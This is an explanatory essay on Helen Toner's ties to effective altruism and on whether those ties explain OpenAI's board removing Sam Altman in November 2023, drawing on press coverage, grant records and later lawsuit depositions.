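# Helen Toner and effective altruism

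## What ties has Helen Toner had to effective altruism?

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher on artificial intelligence policy who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. She has worked there since it opened in 2019, and became its interim executive director in September 2025 and its permanent one in June 2026. She is best known for her role at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She joined its board in 2021, and in November 2023 she was one of four directors who voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

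Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's resources. Much of its early work concerned global poverty. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. Giving What We Can, which the philosopher Toby Ord founded in 2009, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

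The same way of thinking led part of the movement to AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that Karnofsky founded with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, looked for large problems that few others were funding and that money could help address. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that risks from AI would be a major priority that year. His concern was what he called transformative AI, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If there is even a modest chance of that within a few decades, and a modest chance that it goes badly, the expected stakes are enormous, and in 2016 very few people were working on the problem. This argument persuades only people who are willing to act on small probabilities. Open Philanthropy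 (2017) described itself as ready to invest a lot for a fairly small chance of very large impact, while others in the movement continued to focus on malaria nets.

A tie to EA can be a job at one of its organisations, money from one, membership of the community, or belief in the ideas. Toner has had all four kinds of tie, to very different degrees.

### Melbourne and GiveWell

Toner came across EA as a student at the University of Melbourne, where she finished a degree in chemical engineering in 2014, and she helped to organise the local group, EA Melbourne. This counts as community membership because she chose to do it, but it is the most thinly documented of her ties. The wiki profile *Helen Toner* lists her as the group's founder, but only in a machine-written summary, so "organiser" is the safer word. Her organising role doesn't establish what she thought of the movement, and in 2014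 she also published an essay arguing against the label "effective altruist".

By the end of 2015, Toner was on GiveWell's staff. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2015* (2015), employees explained where they were donating. Toner wrote that she was still building up basic savings and gave only modestly, mostly to form the habit. She planned to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets and was GiveWell's main recommendation. She had enjoyed the staff debate over the cost-effectiveness estimates and hoped to give "more serious sums" before long.

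Toner's tie here was her job at GiveWell, with some evidence that she also practised effective altruism, since she gave in the way GiveWell advised and had reasons for it. But working at GiveWell does not by itself show that someone held effective altruist beliefs. In the same post, her colleague David Roodman described splitting his giving between malaria nets, a development think tank, a direct-service charity in Washington and a country dance society. Another colleague, Rebecca Raible, referred to "the effective altruist community" as people whose favourite causes she had not yet looked into properly.

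### Which employer, and when

Profiles of Toner often describe her as having researched AI policy at GiveWell, which is partly right. The confusion comes from how GiveWell and Open Philanthropy grew.

Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a division of GiveWell that could consider giving of any kind. It partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Karnofsky (2017) recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 but stayed inside GiveWell. The two became separate organisations on 1 June 2017, and GiveWell reported that 15 employees, including Karnofsky, left for the new company. Until then, a person could work full-time on Open Philanthropy's grants and still legally be a GiveWell employee. Good Ventures later paid GiveWell about $2.45 million to cover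 eight months of running Open Philanthropy before the split, including staff pay.

GiveWell did not publish the names of all 15, but it is safe to infer that Toner moved with them. Open Philanthropy credited her with work on a grant made in August 2017, two months after the split. In its biography of her, CSET describes her as a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy who advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy and strategy, and does not mention GiveWell.

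Toner's AI policy work was for Open Philanthropy throughout, although her formal employer was GiveWell until June 2017 and Open Philanthropy after that. It is harder to establish when she began this work. The first of the two grants described below dates from May 2017. The 2015 donations post does little to help date it, because GiveWell had encouraged all its staff, including those doing Open Philanthropy work, to put their own values into the cost-effectiveness model.

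Placing Toner's AI work at GiveWell rather than Open Philanthropy associates it with the wrong strand of effective altruism. GiveWell recommended charities backed by extensive evidence. According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy was comfortable with debatable judgement calls and large potential benefits, and the two split partly to keep Open Philanthropy's more arguable work from affecting GiveWell's reputation.

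Both strands were still close to the centre of the movement. 80,000 Hours (2018), itself an EA careers organisation, called Karnofsky one of the most influential figures in EA's development. Toner's years at his two organisations are her strongest employment tie to the movement.

### Two grants from 2017

Open Philanthropy usually named the staff member who looked into a grant proposal as its "grant investigator". Toner had this role on at least two grants.

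The larger grant, made in May 2017, went to the UCLA School of Law. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, it was $1,536,222 for work on the governance of advanced AI, led by two of the school's professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. The plan was for two fellows, on three-year appointments, to join them in research, writing and running workshops.

The other grant supported Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* lists the award as $260,000, made in August 2017. Danzig had already drafted a manuscript on the dangers that new technologies, including AI, pose for the US government. The money let him revise and publish it, host a workshop, and give about four speeches to military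 and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it broadly shared his concerns, particularly his view that the national security community should think more about accidents and emergent risks. It also said his background made him a good person to deliver the message. The manuscript became a report called *Technology Roulette*. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant and increased it to $400,352, with a different investigator.

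The records show that Toner vetted the proposals for these grants. Some accounts say she "recommended" the sums, but Open Philanthropy made the recommendation. After the split, the company that employed her did not pay out grants directly, and the money came from bodies such as Good Ventures. The records also show that she was steering money to a law school and a defence think tank, neither of which is an EA organisation. The concern with catastrophic risk came from the funder, which paid legal scholars and a Pentagon veteran to work on it.

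### Beijing and Georgetown

After leaving Open Philanthropy, Toner spent about nine months of 2018 in Beijing, studying Chinese and the country's AI industry as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. The centre was then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded and counted among the groups in the "risk-focused AI community". This indirect, professional connection to EA puts Toner in the circle where EA and AI research overlapped, but it is weak evidence of anything more.

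CSET is a more substantial tie because of the money involved. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch the new think tank. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and that their choices could do a lot of good or harm depending on details nobody could yet foresee. Good advice would therefore be valuable, and national security officials in particular were inclined to treat technological superiority as the same thing as safety. Open Philanthropy cited *Technology Roulette*, the report that had come out of the grant Toner investigated, for this last point.

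Open Philanthropy also worried that the grant might be premature and that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring on regulation too early. The grant relied heavily on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also noted with approval that he shared its interest in "cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible", which is nearly a definition of EA.

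Toner joined as director of strategy and plans. Open Philanthropy listed seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, with careers at places such as the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and Harvard. Toner was the only one of the seven whose listed career included Open Philanthropy. She did not handle the grant, which Luke Muehlhauser investigated, and she had left Open Philanthropy before taking up the research post in Beijing. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the launch on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

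Open Philanthropy lists further grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which bring its total to about $102 million. An article on CSET's website gives the last grant as $42 million, enough to fund the centre through 2025, and also puts the centre's total funding above $100 million. Toner has therefore worked at a university think tank that an EA-aligned funder created and, for years, largely supported. This funding tie comes through her employer and doesn't show what she or her colleagues believe, but it does give outsiders a fair reason to ask.

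### The seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. In early 2017 it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years, and putting Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, where he and another director would jointly oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said openly that the partnership mattered more to it than the funding. It expected Karnofsky to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for serious analysis of future policy problems.

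It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI still listed Karnofsky as a director in early 2018, after Elon Musk left the board.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit kept control, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. They chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no vote on the board.

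Toner joined that board on 8 September 2021. According to press accounts, Karnofsky had invited her to take his place. OpenAI (2021) did not mention him or EA in its announcement. It described her as CSET's director of strategy and an expert on AI policy and China who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety".

How far Toner's OpenAI board seat was an EA seat depends on which links one considers. Open Philanthropy had acquired the seat through a grant, and Toner took it over from a former colleague. Her employer had also received $38.9 million from Open Philanthropy the month before. But by then the grant's three years had run out and Toner had not worked for Open Philanthropy for about three years, and OpenAI did not appoint her as anyone's delegate.

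### 17 to 21 November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, leaving six. Three of the six worked at the company: Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to remove Altman. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, that this had hindered its oversight, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

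Weekend talks about Altman's return failed, and late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday 20 November Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

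Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, without a seat on the board. Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, would become chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers would become a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted with them, kept his seat.

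## How did commentators use effective altruism to explain the OpenAI board's actions?

The directors who removed Altman gave his lack of candour as their only reason and offered no examples. As The Nation observed in *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, nobody seemed to know what he had been less than candid about, and people began to speculate. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial or safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Two of the four directors, Toner and McCauley, had visible ties to EA, and within three days commentators were using the movement to explain the decision.

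### Khosla's charge

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, made one of the earliest and bluntest accusations in an opinion piece for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which the technology site Slashdot was circulating by Monday 20 November. Khosla wrote that the board members' "religion" of effective altruism "and its misapplication" could have set back enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also wrote that fancy titles can give people "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate, and used Toner's title, director of strategy at CSET, as his example.

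Khosla accused the directors of misunderstanding start-ups and, with the word "religion", of acting on dogma. Only the second complaint depends on EA, since a director can misunderstand start-ups without belonging to any movement. Anyone who accepts that second complaint has little reason to ask what Altman had told the board. Khosla also had money at stake, and the board owed investors like him no duty.

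Khosla's earlier charge of "misapplication" left open the possibility that the doctrine was sound and the directors had applied it badly. By December he had dropped that concession, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that misinformed directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions".

In another Fortune article, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Robison (2023) explained on 7 December that Khosla had been referring to Toner's ties to EA. She described EA as a philosophy that tends towards caution in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks better than people. This definition fits only the part of the movement that works on AI. It also makes the explanation circular, because if EA simply means caution about AGI, then any EA director who dismisses an ambitious chief executive must have acted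 out of caution. Robison did report Toner's denial that AI safety was the reason for the dismissal.

### Why the label was already damaging

Many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism through Sam Bankman-Fried, as Citation Needed points out in *Effective obfuscation*. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and he was the best-known example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account, traces Bankman-Fried's career choice to a 2012 lunch with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. When OpenAI's board acted, a jury had recently convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he was awaiting sentence.

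Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter of 20 November by noting that two start-ups, each founded by a man named Sam, had imploded a year apart. He called the parallel a funny coincidence but said that the companies did share a link to EA. His evidence for OpenAI was that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement. He conceded that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, though his headline implied a stronger connection.

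The comparison with FTX also reverses the roles, as Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* argued two days later. At FTX the effective altruist was the founder, and almost nobody could restrain him. In 2018 EA-aligned employees at his trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out over dishonesty and reckless risks, and resigned when they failed. At OpenAI the directors with EA ties were among those responsible for holding the founder to account.

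Press reports had also linked effective altruism to political influence in Washington. In October 2023, Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over AI regulation. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described this as an organisation "covertly" wielding influence. A month later, commentators could cite both the fraud and this network to explain the OpenAI board's actions.

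### EA as biography

Commentators used effective altruism (EA) to describe Toner's background, to explain the directors' motives, and to name an organised network that they said acted through the board. The first use has the best evidence. The Australian news site Crikey profiled her on 21 November 2023, drawing on a talk she gave at an EA conference in 2017, her LinkedIn page and people who had known her in Australia. In the talk she said she had been planning a career in aid and development when she came across EA. She met two organisers of EA Melbourne and at first thought they were over-enthusiastic "science fiction nerds", but later came to share their concern about AI. Crikey says she was leading the group by 2014, but she cannot have founded it, because it already had two organisers when she met them.

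Crikey went further than this evidence when it wrote that Toner had dedicated her working life to "effective altruism and AI safety", as if these were a single cause. It also said her background had put her in the middle of a fight over AI safety, which is close to a claim about motive. The Australian newsletter Capital Brief, in *I love you all (except for you)*, credited Crikey with discovering where Toner had gone to school. It called her "effective altruist Helen Toner", a label that turned the EA background Crikey had described into an identity.

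The Guardian's profile reported that Toner had called herself an effective altruist. A person's own description is better evidence of identity than a list of employers, although this one is hard to reconcile with her 2014 essay against the label. The bigger problem is that the profile defined the movement by earning to give. That definition leaves out research into which charities work, the pledge to give a tenth of one's income, careers spent working directly on a problem, and the movement's interest in AI. It therefore doesn't help readers understand why an effective altruist would want a seat on an AI company's board.

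Earning to give is also a poor description of Toner's career. According to Crikey, she worked briefly at a Melbourne investment firm before joining GiveWell, and has since worked in grantmaking and policy research. The practice is much more closely associated with Bankman-Fried, so the definition implicitly linked her to him.

### EA as motive

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was early to suggest that effective altruism (EA) had motivated the board. In a post that Roberts quoted on 20 November, he wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) He gave no evidence that it was such a coup. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market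 think tank, suggested that the real story "may be" the board's worries about AI safety, which it traced to EA's influence in Silicon Valley.

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece written before the deal for Altman's return, argued that the board fired him because of ideology. It said the board's stated reason looked like a pretext because an OpenAI executive had ruled out malfeasance. It also said the directors all believed to some degree that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, which is a central concern of EA.

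The piece cited Toner's talks at EA conferences and her job at Open Philanthropy. It also cited a report that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and burned it. It quoted Emmett Shear's alarming remarks about AI, but Shear had no vote on Altman's removal. It gave no evidence about D'Angelo, although the other three directors needed his vote to reach the four-of-six majority that removed Altman. The piece acknowledged that Altman worried about AI risk too, so that worry alone cannot explain why the directors dismissed him.

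### EA as a network

Semafor, a news start-up, treated the board members linked to EA as a bloc. Its article of 21 November, which Obsolete quoted at length, said that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who held three of the six seats, had "deep ties" to EA. It blamed the botched firing on the movement's "strange detachment from practical expertise". Semafor also quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to EA-linked groups, as saying that the crisis showed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". His comment supports the idea that EA concerns shaped how OpenAI was governed, but it is not evidence that anyone coordinated the vote.

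The Daily Beast made the most detailed case from institutional links. McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and she and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toner had taken over Karnofsky's seat on the OpenAI board, and Open Philanthropy had funded CSET. These links are real, and they show that two directors moved in the same circles. The piece concluded from them that "a tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked OpenAI.

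The piece said Toner had "likely directed a large part" of the roughly $300 million that Open Philanthropy gave to groups working on AI risk. This inference is particularly weak, because it relied on a profile that credited her with helping the funder grow from $10 million in grants a year to over $200 million. Helping an organisation expand is different from choosing its AI grants, and the two grants on which Open Philanthropy named her as investigator total about $1.8 million. The piece also brought up Georgetown University's dealings with China, which it connected to Toner mainly through her job there.

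In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the online magazine Spiked on 26 November, Orlowski (2023) wrote that OpenAI rested on EA principles, that EA enthusiasts made up its board, and that the board could destroy the company if it strayed from those principles. But OpenAI's directors answered to its mission, which was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Many effective altruists would endorse that mission, but so would many people who have never heard of EA.

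Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the technology site VentureBeat that none of its board members were effective altruists. The Daily Beast considered this claim debunked, and Obsolete criticized it more harshly. Given Toner's and McCauley's ties to EA, the denial was misleading at best. But EA has no membership list, so OpenAI could deny that its board members were effective altruists while critics pointed to their jobs, talks and board seats.

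### EA's defenders

Obsolete called Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism deep, but objected to the argument Semafor had based on them. Semafor linked D'Angelo to the movement because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and voiced similar concerns about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists whom Obsolete asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. His name had never come up on the movement's main online forum, while Toner's appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Counting mentions is a crude test because it measures how much people discuss someone, but the absence of any mention of D'Angelo is some evidence that he wasn't part of the movement.

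Obsolete also responded to the charge of inexperience, noting that two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded and had only shallow EA ties. It argued that EA's insularity could explain the blunders only if Toner and McCauley had somehow passed it on to them. Obsolete concluded that primarily blaming EA was "a stretch", though it agreed that the movement should respect experience more. It added that Bankman-Fried had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, and that Semafor's article had not disclosed this.

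Platformer offered a more limited defence. It said the board had failed OpenAI as an institution, but that effective altruists had funded research on the long-term consequences of AI before most people had seen a large language model, and that progress since then had made their worries look reasonable.

At the end of November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. He argued that people outside the movement notice it only when it affects something they already care about, such as a famous company, so they see its failures and miss its work on malaria. He estimated that this work and other EA health programmes had saved roughly 200,000 lives, and he considered the movement's backing of a fraudulent billionaire and its part in a failed boardroom fight minor by comparison.

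Alexander, in a defense of EA's overall record, largely accepted the network story about OpenAI. His list of the movement's achievements includes two seats on the board and, half jokingly, majority control of the company "for one wild weekend". The majority claim is doubtful, because Toner and McCauley held only two of the four seats that remained after Altman and Brockman left the board. A majority requires counting D'Angelo or Sutskever as well, and Alexander admitted in a footnote that he was unsure how to count D'Angelo, who had never identified with EA but seemed to have sided with it. Counting people as effective altruists because they voted with effective altruists would make EA control of the vote true by definition. Alexander added in the same footnote that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, had said he believed in effective altruism.

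Some effective altruists were unconvinced by the essay. Pablo (2023) shared it on 29 November, and in the comments elifland agreed that EA had done some very good things but did not think Alexander had shown that its overall effect was positive.

### The label in 2025 and 2026

The label has since become a term of abuse in American politics, usually with no reference to Toner. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, a gap that could have many causes. In September 2026, after AI company leaders called for slower development, the Department of War's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in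 *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described such attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turned into law. In the remarks Scribner and Forlini quoted, officials did not mention Toner or CSET, and they probably use the label to mean an opponent of American AI. Critics on the left may instead mean a member of a wealthy clique. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes a movement that mostly pays its own members, and notes that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks.

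Some political writing names CSET or Toner. In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, the Washington Examiner reported that Georgetown kept paying Ben Buchanan, the director of a CSET project, while he was on loan to the federal government, at a time when nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy. The Examiner also reported that the government reimbursed his salary and benefits every month. In *Inside OpenAI's Ideological Echo Chamber*, The Dossier claimed that Toner had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism before she joined OpenAI's board. The accounts of her career from Crikey, CSET and OpenAI do not include that job.

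## Did effective altruism drive the decision to remove Sam Altman?

The EA explanation holds that the board removed Altman because of some members' EA beliefs or loyalties. If so, one would expect Toner and McCauley to have started the process, the complaints to have been about dangerous products or the pace of development, and the board to have then tried to slow OpenAI down or hand it to people who shared its fears. The board's stated reason was that Altman's lack of candour kept it from overseeing the company. If that was the real reason, one would expect people who dealt with Altman daily to have started the process, the complaints to have been about whether he told the truth, and the board to have then looked for a chief executive it could believe.

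If a director learns that the chief executive misstated whether a model had passed a safety review, the director has a complaint about both candour and safety. Evidence of that kind therefore fits either account.

Most of what the public now knows comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission that Musk had funded. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025. Parts of that testimony became public in January 2026, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard more of it that spring. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had reason to make Altman look dishonest, so their questions were not neutral.

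### Who began it

The testimony suggests that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the process. In a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Toner said it began when Sutskever told her he had serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Sutskever gave a consistent account in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He also said that he had not had much contact with Toner or McCauley that year before he approached Toner.

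After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors because he thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them, and Sutskever used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. When a lawyer asked what action he had considered appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

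Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Before the crisis, in a September 2022 document apparently written for Altman to read, she had objected to constant panic, shifting priorities and his habit of raising problems with other people instead of with her. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

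Murati's document and Sutskever's memo are better evidence of motive than anything the directors said later, because both predate the public argument about EA. The memo is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati for much of it and had not spoken to several of the people it named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman disputed the whole account and told jurors that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). But even if the directors were wrong about Altman, a sincere belief that he had lied could still have been their reason for removing him.

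The four directors who voted to remove Altman had very unequal ties to EA. Toner and McCauley had both held positions at EA organisations, while D'Angelo's only known link is his work with Dustin Moskovitz. Sutskever had no known EA job, grant or community role, though he worried about dangerous AI, as many effective altruists do. Sutskever brought the case against Altman and D'Angelo probably asked for the evidence, so the two directors with the weakest ties to EA took these steps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if EA had driven the decision. Toner and McCauley still mattered, because the removal needed four votes and Sutskever had been waiting for a board that would listen.

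### What the directors complained about

Toner first gave examples in public in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that checks her claims one by one, quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She said, for example, that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, that Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, and that he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

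In her deposition, excerpted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she explained how the fund had come to light. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo about its structure. He emailed the board to find out more, and the replies revealed that Altman owned it. This mattered because Altman counted as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

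She also described an attempt to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 Altman told the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora had a product built on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the board had already agreed that the disqualifying conflict was close involvement with a company training rival frontier models, and Quora trained none. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. Another time, Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

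A director could object to an undisclosed financial interest, or to a large gift to a future overseer, without holding any view about AI risk. The complaint about ChatGPT also had support outside the group of four. Robertson and colleagues reported that Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk who was then a director, testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about the launch. Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

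McCauley's testimony is harder to sort. A lawyer read her a list of incidents, and in the extracts that Heath published she agreed that each had played a part:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his claim that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without that board's review
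- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board
- his claim that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review

The lawyer supplied the list and McCauley mostly answered yes, so it is poor evidence of how she would have ranked the incidents. Four of the six involve safety, and in three of those the complaint is that Altman told the directors something false or left something out. The dispute over a new director was instead about who should govern OpenAI. The candidates included Paul Christiano, a former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked there. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with more of a commercial start-up background, and that he had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

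This dispute is probably the best evidence for the EA explanation. It came before the firing and was directly about whether another person from the circle where EA and AI safety overlap would get a board seat. But McCauley said only that the failure to add members had "exacerbated our concerns". Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner told jurors there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

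### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and not from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

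If true, this rules out the simplest form of the EA explanation, that the directors fired Altman to slow down AI. Toner had also denied that motive. Fortune quoted her in December 2023 as writing that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

The review warrants some caution. The board that commissioned it had inherited a deal to bring Altman back, and OpenAI released a summary instead of the report. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Bret Taylor, the new chairman, could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The judge ruled that testimony about the review's scope would require a separate "mini-trial", but she did not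 find the review unsound.

OpenAI also had an interest in announcing that nobody had dismissed its chief executive over unsafe products. But it had little to gain from publishing WilmerHale's finding that the November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", because this supported three directors whom the company had just replaced. That finding therefore deserves more weight than the rest. It is also compatible with McCauley's list, because directors can object to false statements about safety reviews without believing that the product is dangerous.

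### Toner's paper and the talks with Anthropic

In October 2023, a month before the vote, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote with two others. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that make a promise more believable because breaking it would hurt whoever made it. It compares OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which held back its own chatbot while OpenAI released ChatGPT.

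Sutskever remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to have written it. He discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it. According to testimony that Field and Lopatto summarised in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Altman told Sutskever that another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner resign. McCauley denied having said it.

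The paper shows that Toner admired Anthropic's caution before she voted to remove Altman. But the dispute over it also gave the directors a fresh example of what they took to be his dishonesty, and it gave Toner a personal grievance. Two of the four directors who voted against Altman, Toner and D'Angelo, had by then faced attempts to remove them from the board. A struggle for control of the board would explain much of what happened without reference to EA. The man who brought the case against Altman to Toner had also been willing to see her leave the board, which would be odd if an EA faction was behind the removal.

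The talks with Anthropic came after the vote. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors on the Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were much more supportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

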